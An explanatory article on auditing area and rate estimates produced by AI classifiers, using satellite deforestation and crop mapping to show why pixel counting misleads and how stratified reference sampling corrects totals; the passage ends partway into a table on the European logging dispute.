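# How to audit totals and rates measured by AI, with satellite mapping as the model

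## Why an accurate classifier can give a wrong total

Many statistics now come from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that classify items one at a time, such as patches of land, social media posts or exam answers. Software then adds up the results to give a total, such as the hectares of forest lost in a year, or a rate, such as the share of posts that break a rule. People cannot recheck the millions of classifications behind such a figure, so an auditor can check only a small part of them. Specialists in satellite mapping have faced this problem since the 1970s, when they began to estimate harvests from space. They found that a classifier can be right nearly every time and still produce a total several times too large. They therefore check a random sample of places carefully and estimate the total from that sample.

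### From an image to a number of hectares

A satellite image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel records how strongly one square of ground, often 30 metres on a side, reflects light in several wavelength bands. A classifier is a program that uses these measurements to assign each pixel a category, such as forest, wheat or water, called its machine label.

Erb (1979), in *An Overview of the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment*, describes an early version of the routine. The experiment (LACIE) was a US government project that estimated wheat harvests in several countries. Analysts in Houston took a segment of land measuring 5 by 6 nautical miles and labelled a small percentage of its pixels by hand as wheat or not wheat. A computer learned from those labels, classified all 22,932 pixels in the segment and reported the percentage of wheat. Today's classifiers are far more powerful, but the order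 of the steps has hardly changed.

Pixel counting means calculating an area from such a map by multiplying the number of pixels with a given label by the area of one pixel. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, advises against using this method for any reported figure, because errors in the map carry over into the area.

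### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 hectares of a 1,000,000-hectare region lost their forest during the year, and a classifier is right 98% of the time on both deforested land and the rest. It finds 9,800 of the 10,000 deforested hectares, but it also wrongly labels 2% of the other 990,000 hectares as deforested, which comes to 19,800 hectares. Counting the pixels labeled deforested therefore gives a total of 29,600 hectares, almost three times the true area.

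The 98% is perfectly genuine. But 2% of a very large area is more than 98% of a small one.

Specialists present such results in an error matrix, which machine learning researchers call a confusion matrix. It compares the machine labels with reference labels, which are more trustworthy judgements of the same places.

| Hectares | Reference label: deforested | Reference label: not deforested | Total on the map |
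|---|---|---|---|
| Machine label: deforested | 9,800 | 19,800 | 29,600 |
| Machine label: not deforested | 200 | 970,200 | 970,400 |
| True total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table gives three measures of accuracy. Overall accuracy is the share of all land that is labeled correctly, here 98%. Producer's accuracy, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real deforestation that the map shows (9,800 out of 10,000, also 98%). User's accuracy, called precision in machine learning, is the share of mapped deforestation that is real (9,800 out of 29,600, only 33%). About two-thirds of the land mapped as deforested is therefore still standing forest.

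Overall accuracy is the most commonly quoted figure, but it is nearly useless for a rare class. *Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) gives the extreme case of a map that shows forest everywhere. If 2% of a region has lost its forest, that map is still 98% accurate. In the region above, where the loss is 1%, the same map would be 99% accurate, which is higher than the classifier's accuracy.

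### Commission minus omission

The 19,800 hectares of false alarms in the example are commission errors, meaning land wrongly put into the class. The 200 missed hectares are omission errors. Commission raises the total and omission lowers it, so the error in the total is 19,800 minus 200, or 19,600 hectares, which is the gap between the mapped 29,600 and the true 10,000. *Tree Cover Area Estimation in Europe* (Sannier, Gallego and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias of pixel counting as this difference. Overall accuracy depends on the sum of the two errors, while bias depends on the difference between them, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

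Thirty years earlier Czaplewski (1992), in *Misclassification Bias in Areal Estimates*, had worked out how large the bias would be for classes of different sizes. Let X be the true percentage of a region that belongs to the class, a the classifier's accuracy on land inside the class, and b its accuracy on land outside it. The percentage on the map is then

a × X + (1 − b) × (100 − X).

The first term is the land correctly mapped as the class, and the second is the land wrongly mapped as the class. With both accuracies at 95%, a class that covers 90% of the region appears as 86%, and one that covers 70% appears as 68%. A class that covers half the region is mapped at its true share. One that covers 10% appears as 14%, so the map overstates it by two-fifths.

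Errors in the totals can be larger when the classifier is more accurate for some classes than for others. Czaplewski calculated from a small published error matrix that if forest, water and urban land each covered a third of a region, the map would show about 58% forest, 23% water and 19% urban land.

Classifier errors can also distort trends. In the deforestation example, the formula gives a mapped loss of 20,000 hectares plus 0.96 times the true loss. If the true loss halved to 5,000 hectares the following year and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the mapped loss would fall by only 16%, to 24,800 hectares. With no true loss at all, the map would still show 20,000 hectares. If the error rates shift from one year to the next, a map can show a change that never happened, a possibility that was central to a later dispute over logging in Europe.

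### When the errors cancel

Missed hectares and false alarms cancel out in the total when they are equal. A different classifier might find only 5,000 of the 10,000 deforested hectares and raise 5,000 hectares of false alarms. Its total would be exactly right, even though half of the real loss is missing from the map and half of the mapped loss is not real. This map would work well for a national statistic but badly for a forest ranger, who would probably prefer few false alarms even if the total were too low. Tyukavina and colleagues make this point about sending law enforcement to stop illegal clearing.

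Even a careful map maker can't rely on the errors to balance because, as Sannier and colleagues point out, no theorem guarantees it. The law of large numbers brings the average of a growing random sample closer to the truth, but no similar law applies to classification errors. Classifying ten times as many pixels makes the total look more precise without reducing its bias. In the worked example, the errors would balance only if the classifier raised no more than 200 hectares of false alarms on 990,000 hectares of unaffected land, which means classifying 99.98% of that land correctly.

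Real maps can overstate or understate an area. Sannier and colleagues show the error matrix of a forest map with an overall accuracy of 97%. In a country of 100,000 square kilometres, that map would show 500 square kilometres of forest change where the reference labels give 300. These figures come from rounded cells in the matrix, and the map's user's and producer's accuracies imply an overstatement closer to one half than two-thirds. By contrast, pixel counting put tree cover across Europe in 2015 at 26.9% of the land, below the 29.4% estimated by combining the map with a sample.

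The same work includes a rare case where pixel counting came close to the sample-corrected estimate. In Gabon, where rainforest covers most of the country and looks very distinct from space, pixel counting put forest at 86.1% of the land in 2010, and the corrected estimate was 85.6%. Pixel counting was less accurate for forest loss, which is rarer. It put the net loss between 1990 and 2000 at 0.17% of the country, compared with 0.32% after correction, although the uncertainty around the corrected figure is wide enough to include 0.17%.

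People can also adjust a pixel count until it looks right. Gallego's *Review of the Main Remote Sensing Methods for Crop Area Estimates* describes a European Union project of the 1990s that estimated yearly changes in crop area from images of 60 sites, with no ground surveys of the current year. Analysts could raise or lower the number of pixels in a class by 10% to 30% through their choice of labels, and they already had expectations from farm policy and national publications. The national and EU-level figures looked respectable, but the typical error for common wheat rose from 1% in April, when the analysts had few images or none, to 1.4% in October, when they had the whole season's. A comparison with ground surveys in 1996 found almost no relation, site by site, between the changes analysts read from the images and the changes on the ground. Gallego concluded that prior belief influenced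 the estimates more than the images did. Anyone who can move the threshold at which a model's score becomes a label can adjust a total in the same way.

### What a sound check requires

A reference label is the best practical judgement of what is at a place, made by visiting it or by studying sharper images. Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the common phrase "ground truth" because even field surveys contain mistakes. They ask that the reference label be independent of the map and come from a more accurate method, and they consider these two qualities more important than the number of labels. They also advise map makers to set aside at least 30% of a project's budget for this work.

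Developers usually test a model on training data they held back. This helps them choose between models, but it does not meet the standard. The training data may come from places picked for convenience, or because an earlier version of the model did badly there. Czaplewski warned that training plots often have lower error rates than the region as a whole. If the people who labelled the data made systematic mistakes, the model will have learned them, and the test will count them as correct.

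So the places to check have to come from a probability sample, a random draw in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances can differ between units, as long as the analyst weights the results to match. Such a sample allows design-based inference, which treats the true state of every pixel as fixed and the selection of the sample as the only source of randomness. Because the analyst made the draw, the analyst knows its properties and needs no theory of how the classifier goes wrong. Model-based inference doesn't require a random sample, but its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions about the data.

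A design-based estimate can be made without a map. Olofsson gives the example of 500 randomly chosen places, 72 of which are deforested, so the estimated deforested share of the whole region is 72 divided by 500, or about 14%. Another random sample would give a somewhat different figure, but the average over all possible samples equals the true share, so statisticians call the method unbiased. They report a confidence interval with the estimate to show how much the choice of sample might have affected it.

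The map helps when the class is rare. If only 1% of a region is deforested, 500 random places will contain about five deforested ones, too few for a useful estimate. The map shows where to sample more heavily, and the stratified estimator corrects for the uneven sample by weighting the findings from each part of the map by that part's size. A poor map used in this way makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. All of this assumes that errors in the reference labels are negligible.

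### From LACIE to Gallego's review

Much of this knowledge came from crop surveys. LACIE, run from 1974 to 1977 by NASA and the US departments of agriculture and commerce, aimed to come within 10% of the true harvest nine times in ten. Its area estimates for US spring wheat were 10.7% too low in the first phase, 14% too low in the second and less than 1% too low in the third. Erb concluded that checking accuracy requires considerable data from the ground. GAO's *Crop Forecasting by Satellite* (1978), an audit for Congress, noted that one Soviet estimate had come close to actual production only because errors in area and in yield per hectare offset each other. For Iowa's maize and soybeans of 1978, the Department of Agriculture combined satellite images with its own ground survey. *Crop-area estimates from Landsat* (Hanuschak, Sigman and colleagues, 1980) reported that the results were substantially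 more precise than those from the ground data alone. In 1982 Card brought the stratified estimator from survey statistics into remote sensing, with equations and a numerical example. European crop inventories between 1988 and 1993 also combined ground surveys with classified images, and gained useful precision from classifiers that were right only about half the time. Gallego's 2004 review of area estimation brought these methods together and criticised pixel counting. Practice lagged well behind. Olofsson and colleagues later reviewed the articles on land change in two leading journals from 2005 to 2010 and found that all but a few ignored bias and uncertainty.

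### Too many units, or units too hard to judge

People can be unable to check a machine's work because there is too much of it or because each item is too hard to judge. A person can usually tell from a sharp image whether a hectare of forest has gone, but no one can look at every hectare on Earth. Random sampling deals with this problem of volume. It doesn't help when people can't reliably judge even a single item, however much time they have, because the reference labels for the sample would also be doubtful.

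LACIE ran into both problems. Its analysts could not label every pixel, and GAO found that the satellite technology of the day could not adequately separate spring wheat from other grains. The analysts instead measured "small grains" as a group and estimated the wheat share with a separate statistical model. A visitor to the field could have identified the crop, so the difficulty lay in the analysts' evidence rather than in the question itself. For some AI outputs, there may be no such direct check.

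AI researchers call the study of that harder situation scalable oversight. It covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided because of its difficulty, rather than its volume. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

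The paper proposes studying the problem with tasks that human specialists can do but that ordinary people and current models, each working alone, cannot. The specialists' answers serve as reference labels. In a first trial, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. The design works because somebody knows the right answers, which an auditor of a system more capable than the specialists would not have.

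Dividing the problem into volume and difficulty is an inference from comparing the two fields. Neither the mapping specialists nor the oversight researchers cited here divide it in these terms. The boundary between the two can also move. Judging whether a post breaks a rule is easy when the rule concerns nudity and much harder when it concerns irony, and a single sample may contain both kinds of case.

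## A deforestation map, sampled and corrected step by step

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) audits one map from start to finish, from deciding how many pixels to check to calculating a confidence interval for the area of forest lost. The map and its errors are invented, so the example isn't evidence about real maps, but it includes every number needed to redo the calculations.

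The map shows how forest cover in a region changed between 2000 and 2010. It covers 900,000 hectares with 10 million pixels from the US Landsat satellites, each pixel 30 metres on a side. A classifier has labelled 18,000 hectares as deforestation (0.020 of the region), 13,500 as forest gain (0.015), 288,000 as stable forest (0.320) and 580,500 as stable non-forest (0.645). Someone who only counted pixels would report 18,000 hectares of deforestation.

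An audit has three parts. The sampling design is the rule for choosing which pixels to check. The response design is the procedure for giving each chosen pixel a reference label and deciding whether the map agrees with it. The analysis uses those labels to estimate accuracy and area, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Before any of this, Olofsson and colleagues inspect the map by eye and correct its obvious mistakes, since a plainly unusable map isn't worth the expense of a careful sample.

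### Choosing which pixels to check

Projects can't always draw a true probability sample. If cloud covers part of the region in every reference image, or a field visit would be too dangerous, the pixels there have no chance of getting a reference label. Olofsson and colleagues ask auditors to report how much of the region these gaps cover. When the gaps are large, auditors have to judge for themselves how well the remaining sample represents the whole region.

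They recommend stratified random sampling, which means drawing a separate random sample from each of several groups of pixels, called strata. Here the strata are the four map classes. A simple random sample of 640 pixels would include only about 13 from the mapped deforestation, but with strata the auditor can choose to take 75.

Auditors can also draw pixels in clusters, such as all the pixels in one square block. This saves money when they have to buy sharp images or travel to the site, but neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so each extra one adds little information. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study by Gallego in which a block 10 kilometres square gave no more information about land cover than 25 randomly scattered points. Such a block would contain about 111,000 Landsat pixels. Olofsson and colleagues therefore advise against clusters unless the savings are substantial.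 Even so, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide for map makers, describes combining strata and clusters as a widely adopted practice.

The next decision is how many pixels to check. The answer depends on how accurate the map is, which nobody knows yet, so the auditor has to guess. Olofsson and colleagues guess user's accuracies of 0.70 for deforestation, 0.60 for forest gain, 0.90 for stable forest and 0.95 for stable non-forest. They also choose a target standard error of 0.01 for overall accuracy. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the truth because of the luck of the draw, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The sample size is then

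n ≈ (Σ Wᵢ × Sᵢ ÷ target standard error)², with Sᵢ = √(Uᵢ × (1 − Uᵢ)).

Wᵢ is the share of the region in stratum i, Uᵢ is the guessed user's accuracy there, and Σ means the sum over the strata. The four products are 0.0092, 0.0073, 0.0960 and 0.1406, which add up to 0.2531. Dividing this sum by 0.01 and squaring the result gives 641 pixels, which rounding in the later steps reduces to 640.

This calculation is based on overall accuracy, the least informative measure for a rare class, and does not ensure a useful interval for deforestation. Under the article's own planning assumptions, an interval of plus or minus 10% around the deforested area would require about 6,900 pixels, even if the auditor divided them optimally among the strata.

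### Dividing the sample among the strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the sample equal to its share of the region, while equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of sample units. Olofsson and colleagues compare these two with three compromises. For planning, they use a hypothetical error matrix based on past experience. The last two columns show the expected standard errors.

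| Pixels in deforestation / gain / stable forest / stable non-forest | Standard error of user's accuracy for deforestation | Standard error of deforested area (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 / 160 / 160 / 160 (equal) | 0.036 | 4,035 |
| 100 / 100 / 149 / 292 | 0.046 | 3,307 |
| 75 / 75 / 165 / 325 (chosen) | 0.053 | 3,138 |
| 50 / 50 / 182 / 358 | 0.065 | 3,125 |
| 13 / 10 / 205 / 413 (proportional) | 0.132 | 3,600 |

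The published standard errors for area are 1% to 3% lower than the rounded planning matrix implies, but the order is the same.

Of the five allocations, equal allocation gives the most precise estimate of user's accuracy and the least precise estimate of area. Only pixels inside the mapped deforestation help to measure its user's accuracy, but the total area also includes deforestation that the map missed, which can lie anywhere in the other 98% of the region. Moving sample pixels into the mapped deforestation therefore improves the estimate of user's accuracy but leaves fewer pixels for finding missed deforestation. Proportional allocation puts too few pixels in the mapped deforestation. With only 13 there, the auditor can hardly tell how much of it is real, which also makes the area estimate less certain.

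Neyman allocation, the best allocation for a single estimate, gives each stratum a number of pixels proportional to Wᵢ × √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the expected share of the stratum that is actually deforested. Large strata get more pixels, and so do strata where the answer is uncertain. With the planning matrix, this rule puts about 69 pixels in mapped deforestation, 190 in stable forest, 381 in stable non-forest and none in forest gain, where pᵢ is assumed to be zero. The standard error of the deforested area would be only about 6% lower than with the chosen split. With no pixels in forest gain, the auditor would learn nothing about that class's accuracy and would break the requirement that every pixel have some chance of selection.

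Since most audits have several aims, Olofsson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, taking 50 to 100 pixels from each rare class and dividing the rest in proportion to area. They take 75 from each of the two rare classes, and 165 and 325 from the other two. A bad division makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, so the auditor doesn't have to get it exactly right.

### Giving each pixel a reference label

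In the example, three analysts inspect each of the 640 pixels by eye, using Landsat images and Google Earth imagery from around the same dates. The classifier also used Landsat images, an overlap that Olofsson and colleagues accept as long as the analysts' method is more accurate than the classifier's. It can be, because the analysts look at only one pixel in every 15,625 and so can examine each one closely. UCGIS's *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, a reference entry, counts this close attention as a key advantage of sampling. It adds that for changes dating back to 1990, old satellite images may be the only evidence left.

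The analysts need written rules, since many pixels don't fit a single category. A pixel may be half forest and half field, or hold scattered trees that could count either way. Olofsson and colleagues recommend recording a second label for such cases, along with the analyst's confidence. Someone must decide before the analysis whether a match with the second label counts as agreement, since counting it will make the map look more accurate.

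An analyst can also record an error where there is none if the reference image and the map cover different dates. If the map runs from July 2000 to July 2010, an analyst looking at an image from autumn 2010 might wrongly record a clearing from that August as an omission error.

Analysts also disagree with each other. One Canadian project that Olofsson and colleagues describe used seven interpreters, who often disagreed, especially on rare and finely divided classes. A project in the Brazilian Amazon required five interpreters to agree on each label and treated the result as the truth. Comparing interpreters shows how consistent they are, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Even small errors in the reference labels can badly bias an area estimate.

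### From 640 labels to a number of hectares

The sample produces the following counts. Each row is a map class and each column a reference label.

| | Deforestation | Forest gain | Stable forest | Stable non-forest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map: deforestation | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| Map: forest gain | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 |
| Map: stable forest | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 |
| Map: stable non-forest | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 |
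| Total | 69 | 56 | 175 | 340 | 640 |

The analysts found deforestation at 69 of the 640 pixels, or 10.8%. Applying that percentage to the whole region would give about 97,000 hectares, which is far too high because the sample deliberately included extra pixels from places mapped as deforested. Each sampled pixel in those places represents 240 hectares (18,000 divided by 75), compared with 1,745 hectares in stable forest and 1,786 in stable non-forest.

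The stratified estimator makes this correction. For any class k, its estimated share of the region is

p̂ₖ = Σ Wᵢ × (nᵢₖ ÷ nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of pixels sampled in stratum i, and nᵢₖ is the number of those whose reference label is k. For deforestation, this gives

0.020 × 66/75 + 0.015 × 0/75 + 0.320 × 1/165 + 0.645 × 2/325 = 0.0235.

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 900,000 hectares gives 21,158 hectares. The estimator removes false alarms from the map's 18,000 hectares, leaving 15,840, and then adds 5,318 hectares for deforestation that the map missed.

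The estimated variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

V(p̂ₖ) = Σ Wᵢ² × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) ÷ (nᵢ − 1), with pᵢ = nᵢₖ ÷ nᵢ.

A stratum adds to the variance if it is large, if its pixels are a mixture, or if the auditor checked few of them. In units of one millionth, the mapped deforestation contributes 0.57, forest gain nothing, stable forest 3.76 and stable non-forest 7.85. The sum is 12.19 millionths, and its square root is 0.00349, which corresponds to 3,142 hectares. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the published result of 21,158 ± 6,158 hectares. (The manuscript prints the standard error as 34,097 pixels. This is a slip for 34,907, the figure that the published interval requires.)

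The interval runs from 15,000 to about 27,300 hectares, which includes the original 18,000. Olofsson and colleagues write that the map underestimated deforestation by 3,158 hectares. That is the best estimate, but the sample is too small to rule out that the map was right, or even that it overstated the loss. Unlike pixel counting, the audit gives a range that reflects the uncertainty in the total.

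The same procedure lowers the estimate of forest gain from 13,500 hectares to 11,686 ± 3,756. The estimates for the two stable classes change little. Stable forest falls from 288,000 to 285,770 hectares, and stable non-forest rises from 580,500 to 581,386.

Producer's accuracy needs the same weighting. The map had correctly labelled 66 of the 69 deforested pixels in the sample, an unweighted producer's accuracy of 96%. Weighting lowers it to 75%, give or take 21 percentage points. User's accuracy is 88%, give or take 7 points, and doesn't need weighting because it concerns a single stratum. Because weighting can change producer's accuracy this much, Olofsson and colleagues want the error matrix published as shares of area as well as counts.

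They also discourage using the kappa coefficient, a popular score that reduces the agreement between map and reference labels by the amount attributed to chance. They object that its model of chance is unrealistic, that it understates how often a user will find the map correct, and that it rises and falls with overall accuracy anyway.

### Three missed pixels

Three pixels in the sample were deforested, but the map labeled one as stable forest and two as stable non-forest. The next table shows how much these errors matter.

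| Stratum | Deforested pixels in the sample | Hectares added to the estimate | Share of the estimate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 66 of 75 | 15,840 | 75% | 5% |
| Forest gain | 0 of 75 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Stable forest | 1 of 165 | 1,745 | 8% | 31% |
| Stable non-forest | 2 of 325 | 3,572 | 17% | 64% |

These three pixels account for a quarter of the estimated deforestation and about 95% of its variance. For forest gain, a single missed pixel accounts for 15% of the estimate and 87% of the variance. The map is quite good in these strata, where it missed deforestation at only 3 of 490 places. But the strata cover 96.5% of the region, so even a tiny error rate adds up to thousands of hectares, and a rate that small is hard to estimate precisely from a few pixels.

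If the true rates of missed deforestation were those found here, about one sample in 20 would contain no missed pixels. Such a sample would give an estimate close to 15,840 hectares, with an interval of only about 1,300 hectares on either side, which would exclude the true total of 21,158. This happens because the usual formula treats a stratum with no observed errors as if it certainly had none. A very narrow interval for a rare class is therefore a reason to ask how many omissions the auditor found and how many pixels they checked in the large strata.

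Some countries receive payments for reducing deforestation. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) warn in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* that omission errors can leave a country without valid statistical evidence of a reduction, and so without the payment. In the worked example, if a second audit ten years later used a new sample and had the same standard error, deforestation would have to fall by about 8,700 hectares, or 41%, before the difference could be clearly distinguished from sampling error.

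The simplest remedy is to check more pixels in the two stable strata, where most of the variance arises. Adding 225 pixels there would narrow the interval from ±6,158 to about ±5,150 hectares. Adding them to the mapped deforestation instead would quadruple the sample in that stratum but narrow the interval only to about ±6,050 hectares. Halving the original ±6,158 would take about 1,800 extra pixels in the stable strata.

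A remedy that takes less work is to split the large strata so that the likely omissions fall into a small one. Auditors often do this with a buffer, a band of pixels around the mapped change. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* recommends buffers for very rare classes. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) used one around mapped plantations because missed tree crops are most likely to be next to those already on the map. According to the paper, the buffer reduces bias from omission errors. In a stratified estimate, though, it mainly reduces the variance, because the estimator already accounts for missed land on average.

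How well a buffer works depends on where the missed deforestation is. Suppose the auditor in the worked example moves 36,000 hectares around the mapped deforestation, along with 75 of the sampled pixels, out of the stable strata and into a buffer. If all the missed deforestation lies inside the buffer, the interval shrinks to about ±3,200 hectares, little more than half its former width. If only half of it does, the interval is still about ±5,200 hectares, because each missed pixel found outside the buffer now represents more than 2,000 hectares. A buffer helps little if many clearings are far from any mapped change, and an auditor can't know in advance how many are. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues also propose splitting the large stable strata, but they call for more research before recommending anything further.

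### What a poor map costs

The stratified estimate uses the reference labels to determine how much land is deforested. It uses the map only to define the strata and their areas, which are known exactly even if the map's labels are wrong. Within each stratum, a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share that is deforested. Multiplying each share by the stratum's area and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the total.

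The estimate's precision does depend on the map. In the variance formula, p × (1 − p) is zero when a stratum is entirely deforested or has no deforestation, and it grows as the stratum becomes more mixed. A perfect map would sort the pixels into pure strata, leaving no sampling error. A worse map leaves the strata more mixed, which widens the interval.

Suppose someone had drawn the four strata at random, so that deforestation was equally common in all of them. The same 640 pixels would then give a margin of about ±11,700 hectares, against ±6,158 with the actual map. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would be less precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size, which needs no map and would give about ±10,600 hectares. This is because 150 of the pixels would be concentrated in 3.5% of the region for no benefit. A simple random sample would need nearly 1,900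 pixels to match the precision of the actual design, so the map saves more than 1,200 reference labels by this measure.

*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024), which compares the stratified estimator with a newer method called prediction-powered inference, explains that an accurate map narrows the interval by reducing the variance within each stratum. *Using a simulation analysis to evaluate the impact of crop mapping error* tested crop maps with eight levels of simulated error and different sample sizes, and found that reducing the mapping error improved efficiency the most. Researchers are still studying the relation between map and sample. Skakun (2025) examines it for stratified random sampling in *The Impact of Map Accuracy on Area Estimation with Remotely Sensed Data*, and Adebayo, Nakalembe and colleagues (2026) consider map accuracy and sampling design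 together for cropland in six African countries in *Optimizing satellite-based cropland area estimation through integrated map accuracy assessment*.

Because the reference labels don't depend on the map, auditors can reuse them when the map changes. *Europe's land take and the loss of nature and cropland*, a study of land lost to building, identified new construction wherever a score for built-up land was rising faster than a threshold of 0.05. The team then redrew the map with thresholds from 0.03 to 0.07, sorted their 9,893 reference labels into the new map classes and recalculated the accuracy each time. The results supported 0.05. However, the team had used the first 1,000 sampled locations to help set the threshold, and the full sample seems to include them. Olofsson and colleagues ask for an audit sample separate from any data used to develop the classifier. Reusing the locations could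 make the map look somewhat more accurate than it is.

Even a map with a high accuracy score still needs the sample. The South American tree crop map has an overall accuracy of 99%, with a user's accuracy of 82% and a producer's accuracy of 95%. Those last two figures imply that pixel counting would overstate tree crop area by about 16%. The study therefore warns that adding up the map's pixels will not reproduce its area estimates.

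### The 2025 protocol

The protocol of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, which Tyukavina and colleagues revised in November 2025, turns much of this practice into guidance for people who make and use continental or global maps. It updates a 2006 guide that did not cover area estimation. The protocol states that there is no single best method, but it is firm on several points.

They rule out reporting areas from pixel counts, and they note that one sample can be used to estimate both area and accuracy. Map makers should plan that sample before they start on the map. The protocol sets aside 30% of the budget for checking a few hundred or a few thousand pixels, which is reasonable because mapping itself has become cheap. *Practical global sampling methods for estimating area and map accuracy* notes that cloud computing now lets a team produce several versions of a global map within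 days. It takes longer to find out which of them, if any, is right.

Tyukavina and colleagues also tell map makers to measure the uncertainty in the reference labels and either reduce it or include it in the final estimate. They put the quality of the labels ahead of their number, and the worked example shows why. A single wrong reference label in stable non-forest would change the estimated deforestation by 1,786 hectares, or about 8%. The number of labels still matters, because even perfect labels for the same 640 pixels would leave an interval of thousands of hectares.

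Under the protocol, a model's own measure of its uncertainty, such as how much its output varies between runs, does not count as an accuracy assessment, because a classifier can make the same mistake consistently. Tyukavina and colleagues regard a map that nobody has checked against reference data as a prototype that should not be used as a source of information. They also want map makers to describe their methods in detail and publish the reference labels so that others can verify the result. Many published maps still do not meet this standard. The protocol also recommends assessing each new version of a map.

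A global map that is accurate overall may be inaccurate in a country where the forests, farming or cloud cover are different. In the protocol, Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants to use a global map for a country or region to assess its accuracy there separately first.

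## The disputed surge in European logging, 2020 to 2022

A map's accuracy can change from year to year as well as from country to country. In 2020 a team at the European Commission used a satellite map to report a surge in logging across the European Union. The report's critics included foresters who work with the national field surveys of Finland and Sweden, and one of the map's makers. The Commission team later reduced its estimate, but the two sides never agreed on how much logging had increased.

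### A 49% increase from counted pixels

In *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated yearly logging in 26 EU countries from 2004 to 2018. They used Global Forest Change, a map that University of Maryland researchers make from Landsat images. It gives the year each 30-metre pixel lost its tree cover. The team removed losses from fires and major windstorms, treated the rest as harvest and added up the pixels.

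The measured yearly harvested area was 49% higher in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015. The team added a second map, showing the weight of living trees, and estimated that harvested biomass rose by 69%. Sweden and Finland accounted for more than half of the increase in area.

The team looked for the cause by elimination. Ageing forests could explain at most a tenth of the increase, and the team believed it had already excluded natural disturbances. That left wood markets and policy, although the team admitted that a causal link was hard to prove. The EU counts on its forests to absorb carbon, so more logging would mean deeper emission cuts elsewhere. Parliament and Council were debating a new forest strategy at the time. The article set off a heated political and scientific debate, according to *Is forest harvesting increasing in Europe*, a post by the Catalan forestry research centre CTFC.

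The team checked the map by comparing 620 mapped patches from 2012 and another 620 from 2017 with sharper images, where such images existed. But every patch came from land that the map showed as logged, so the check could find false alarms but not missed logging. It also showed that the map was more accurate in 2017 than in 2012, probably because of the Landsat 8 satellite, which began work in 2013. The team still considered the result reliable because the jump came in 2016.

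### How better detection looks like more logging

Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests*, argued that most of the jump came from changes in the detection of forest loss on the map, which their co-author Peter Potapov had helped to make. They wrote that detection had improved since 2013, with a major enhancement in 2015, and that the map picked up much more selective logging and storm damage than before.

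In Czaplewski's formula, the mapped area is r × A + c, where A is the area actually logged, r is the share of it that the map detects, and c is the area of false alarms. Suppose loggers cut 100,000 hectares every year, and the map detects 60% of this until 2015 and 80% afterwards, with no false alarms. The mapped area rises from 60,000 to 80,000 hectares a year, an increase of one-third, even though the area logged stays the same.

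Late detection makes the apparent jump bigger. The weaker detector misses 200,000 hectares over five years. If the better one finds a quarter of that area in its first three years, and dates each clearing to the year it was found, it adds nearly 17,000 hectares a year to the measured total, which raises the apparent increase to 61%.

Correcting this requires a separate reference sample for each period, because each has its own values of r and c. An auditor who measured the 80% detection rate in the later period and applied it to both would get 75,000 and 100,000 hectares, and would still find a false increase of one-third. The same should hold for any classifier that changes between two measurements. If a company replaces the model that flags rule-breaking posts, the share of flagged posts can rise even if what people post hasn't changed.

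Palahí and colleagues had several pieces of evidence that this had happened in Europe. The map showed similar jumps after 2015 in the temperate forests of Asia and North America. In Italy, the harvested area that the Commission team reported each year rose and fell with the map's accuracy. In Sweden and Finland, two-thirds of the harvested area comes from thinning, in which loggers remove some trees and leave the rest to grow, so a detector that begins to pick up thinning will record a lot of it there.

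They also objected that many of the supposed logging hotspots were places where insects or storms had killed the trees, including parts of the Czech Republic infested with bark beetles. According to official timber statistics, Europe's harvest had grown by about 6% between the two periods, mostly because the economy had recovered from recession.

### A new estimate for Finland and Sweden

In *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al*, published in the same journal, the Commission team (Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues, 2021) accepted that the map had changed but doubted that this explained most of the increase. A more sensitive detector should mainly find more small clearings, yet the area in patches of 2 hectares or more had grown by 59%, compared with 50% for smaller patches. Only 10 of the 26 countries showed a statistically significant increase. In Canada, China, Russia and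 the United States, the map showed forestry losses rising by an average of 15%, about a quarter of the rise it showed for the EU.

These tests are reasonable, but they work only if the change in the algorithm had much the same effect everywhere. Critics later replied that the algorithm is non-linear, so an update can cause a jump in one region and none in another.

The team's better evidence came from a new sample of 5,337 points in Finland and Sweden, 1,846 of them from mapped loss and the rest from mapped stable forest. The team applied the stratified estimator to each period separately. Analysts looked at sharp aerial and satellite images and counted a pixel as harvested only if it had lost more than half of its tree cover, which restricted the estimate to clear-cuts. The areas below are in thousands of hectares. The last two rows are calculated from the team's published error matrices.

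| | 2011–2015 (5 years) | 2016–2018 (3 years) | Change in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
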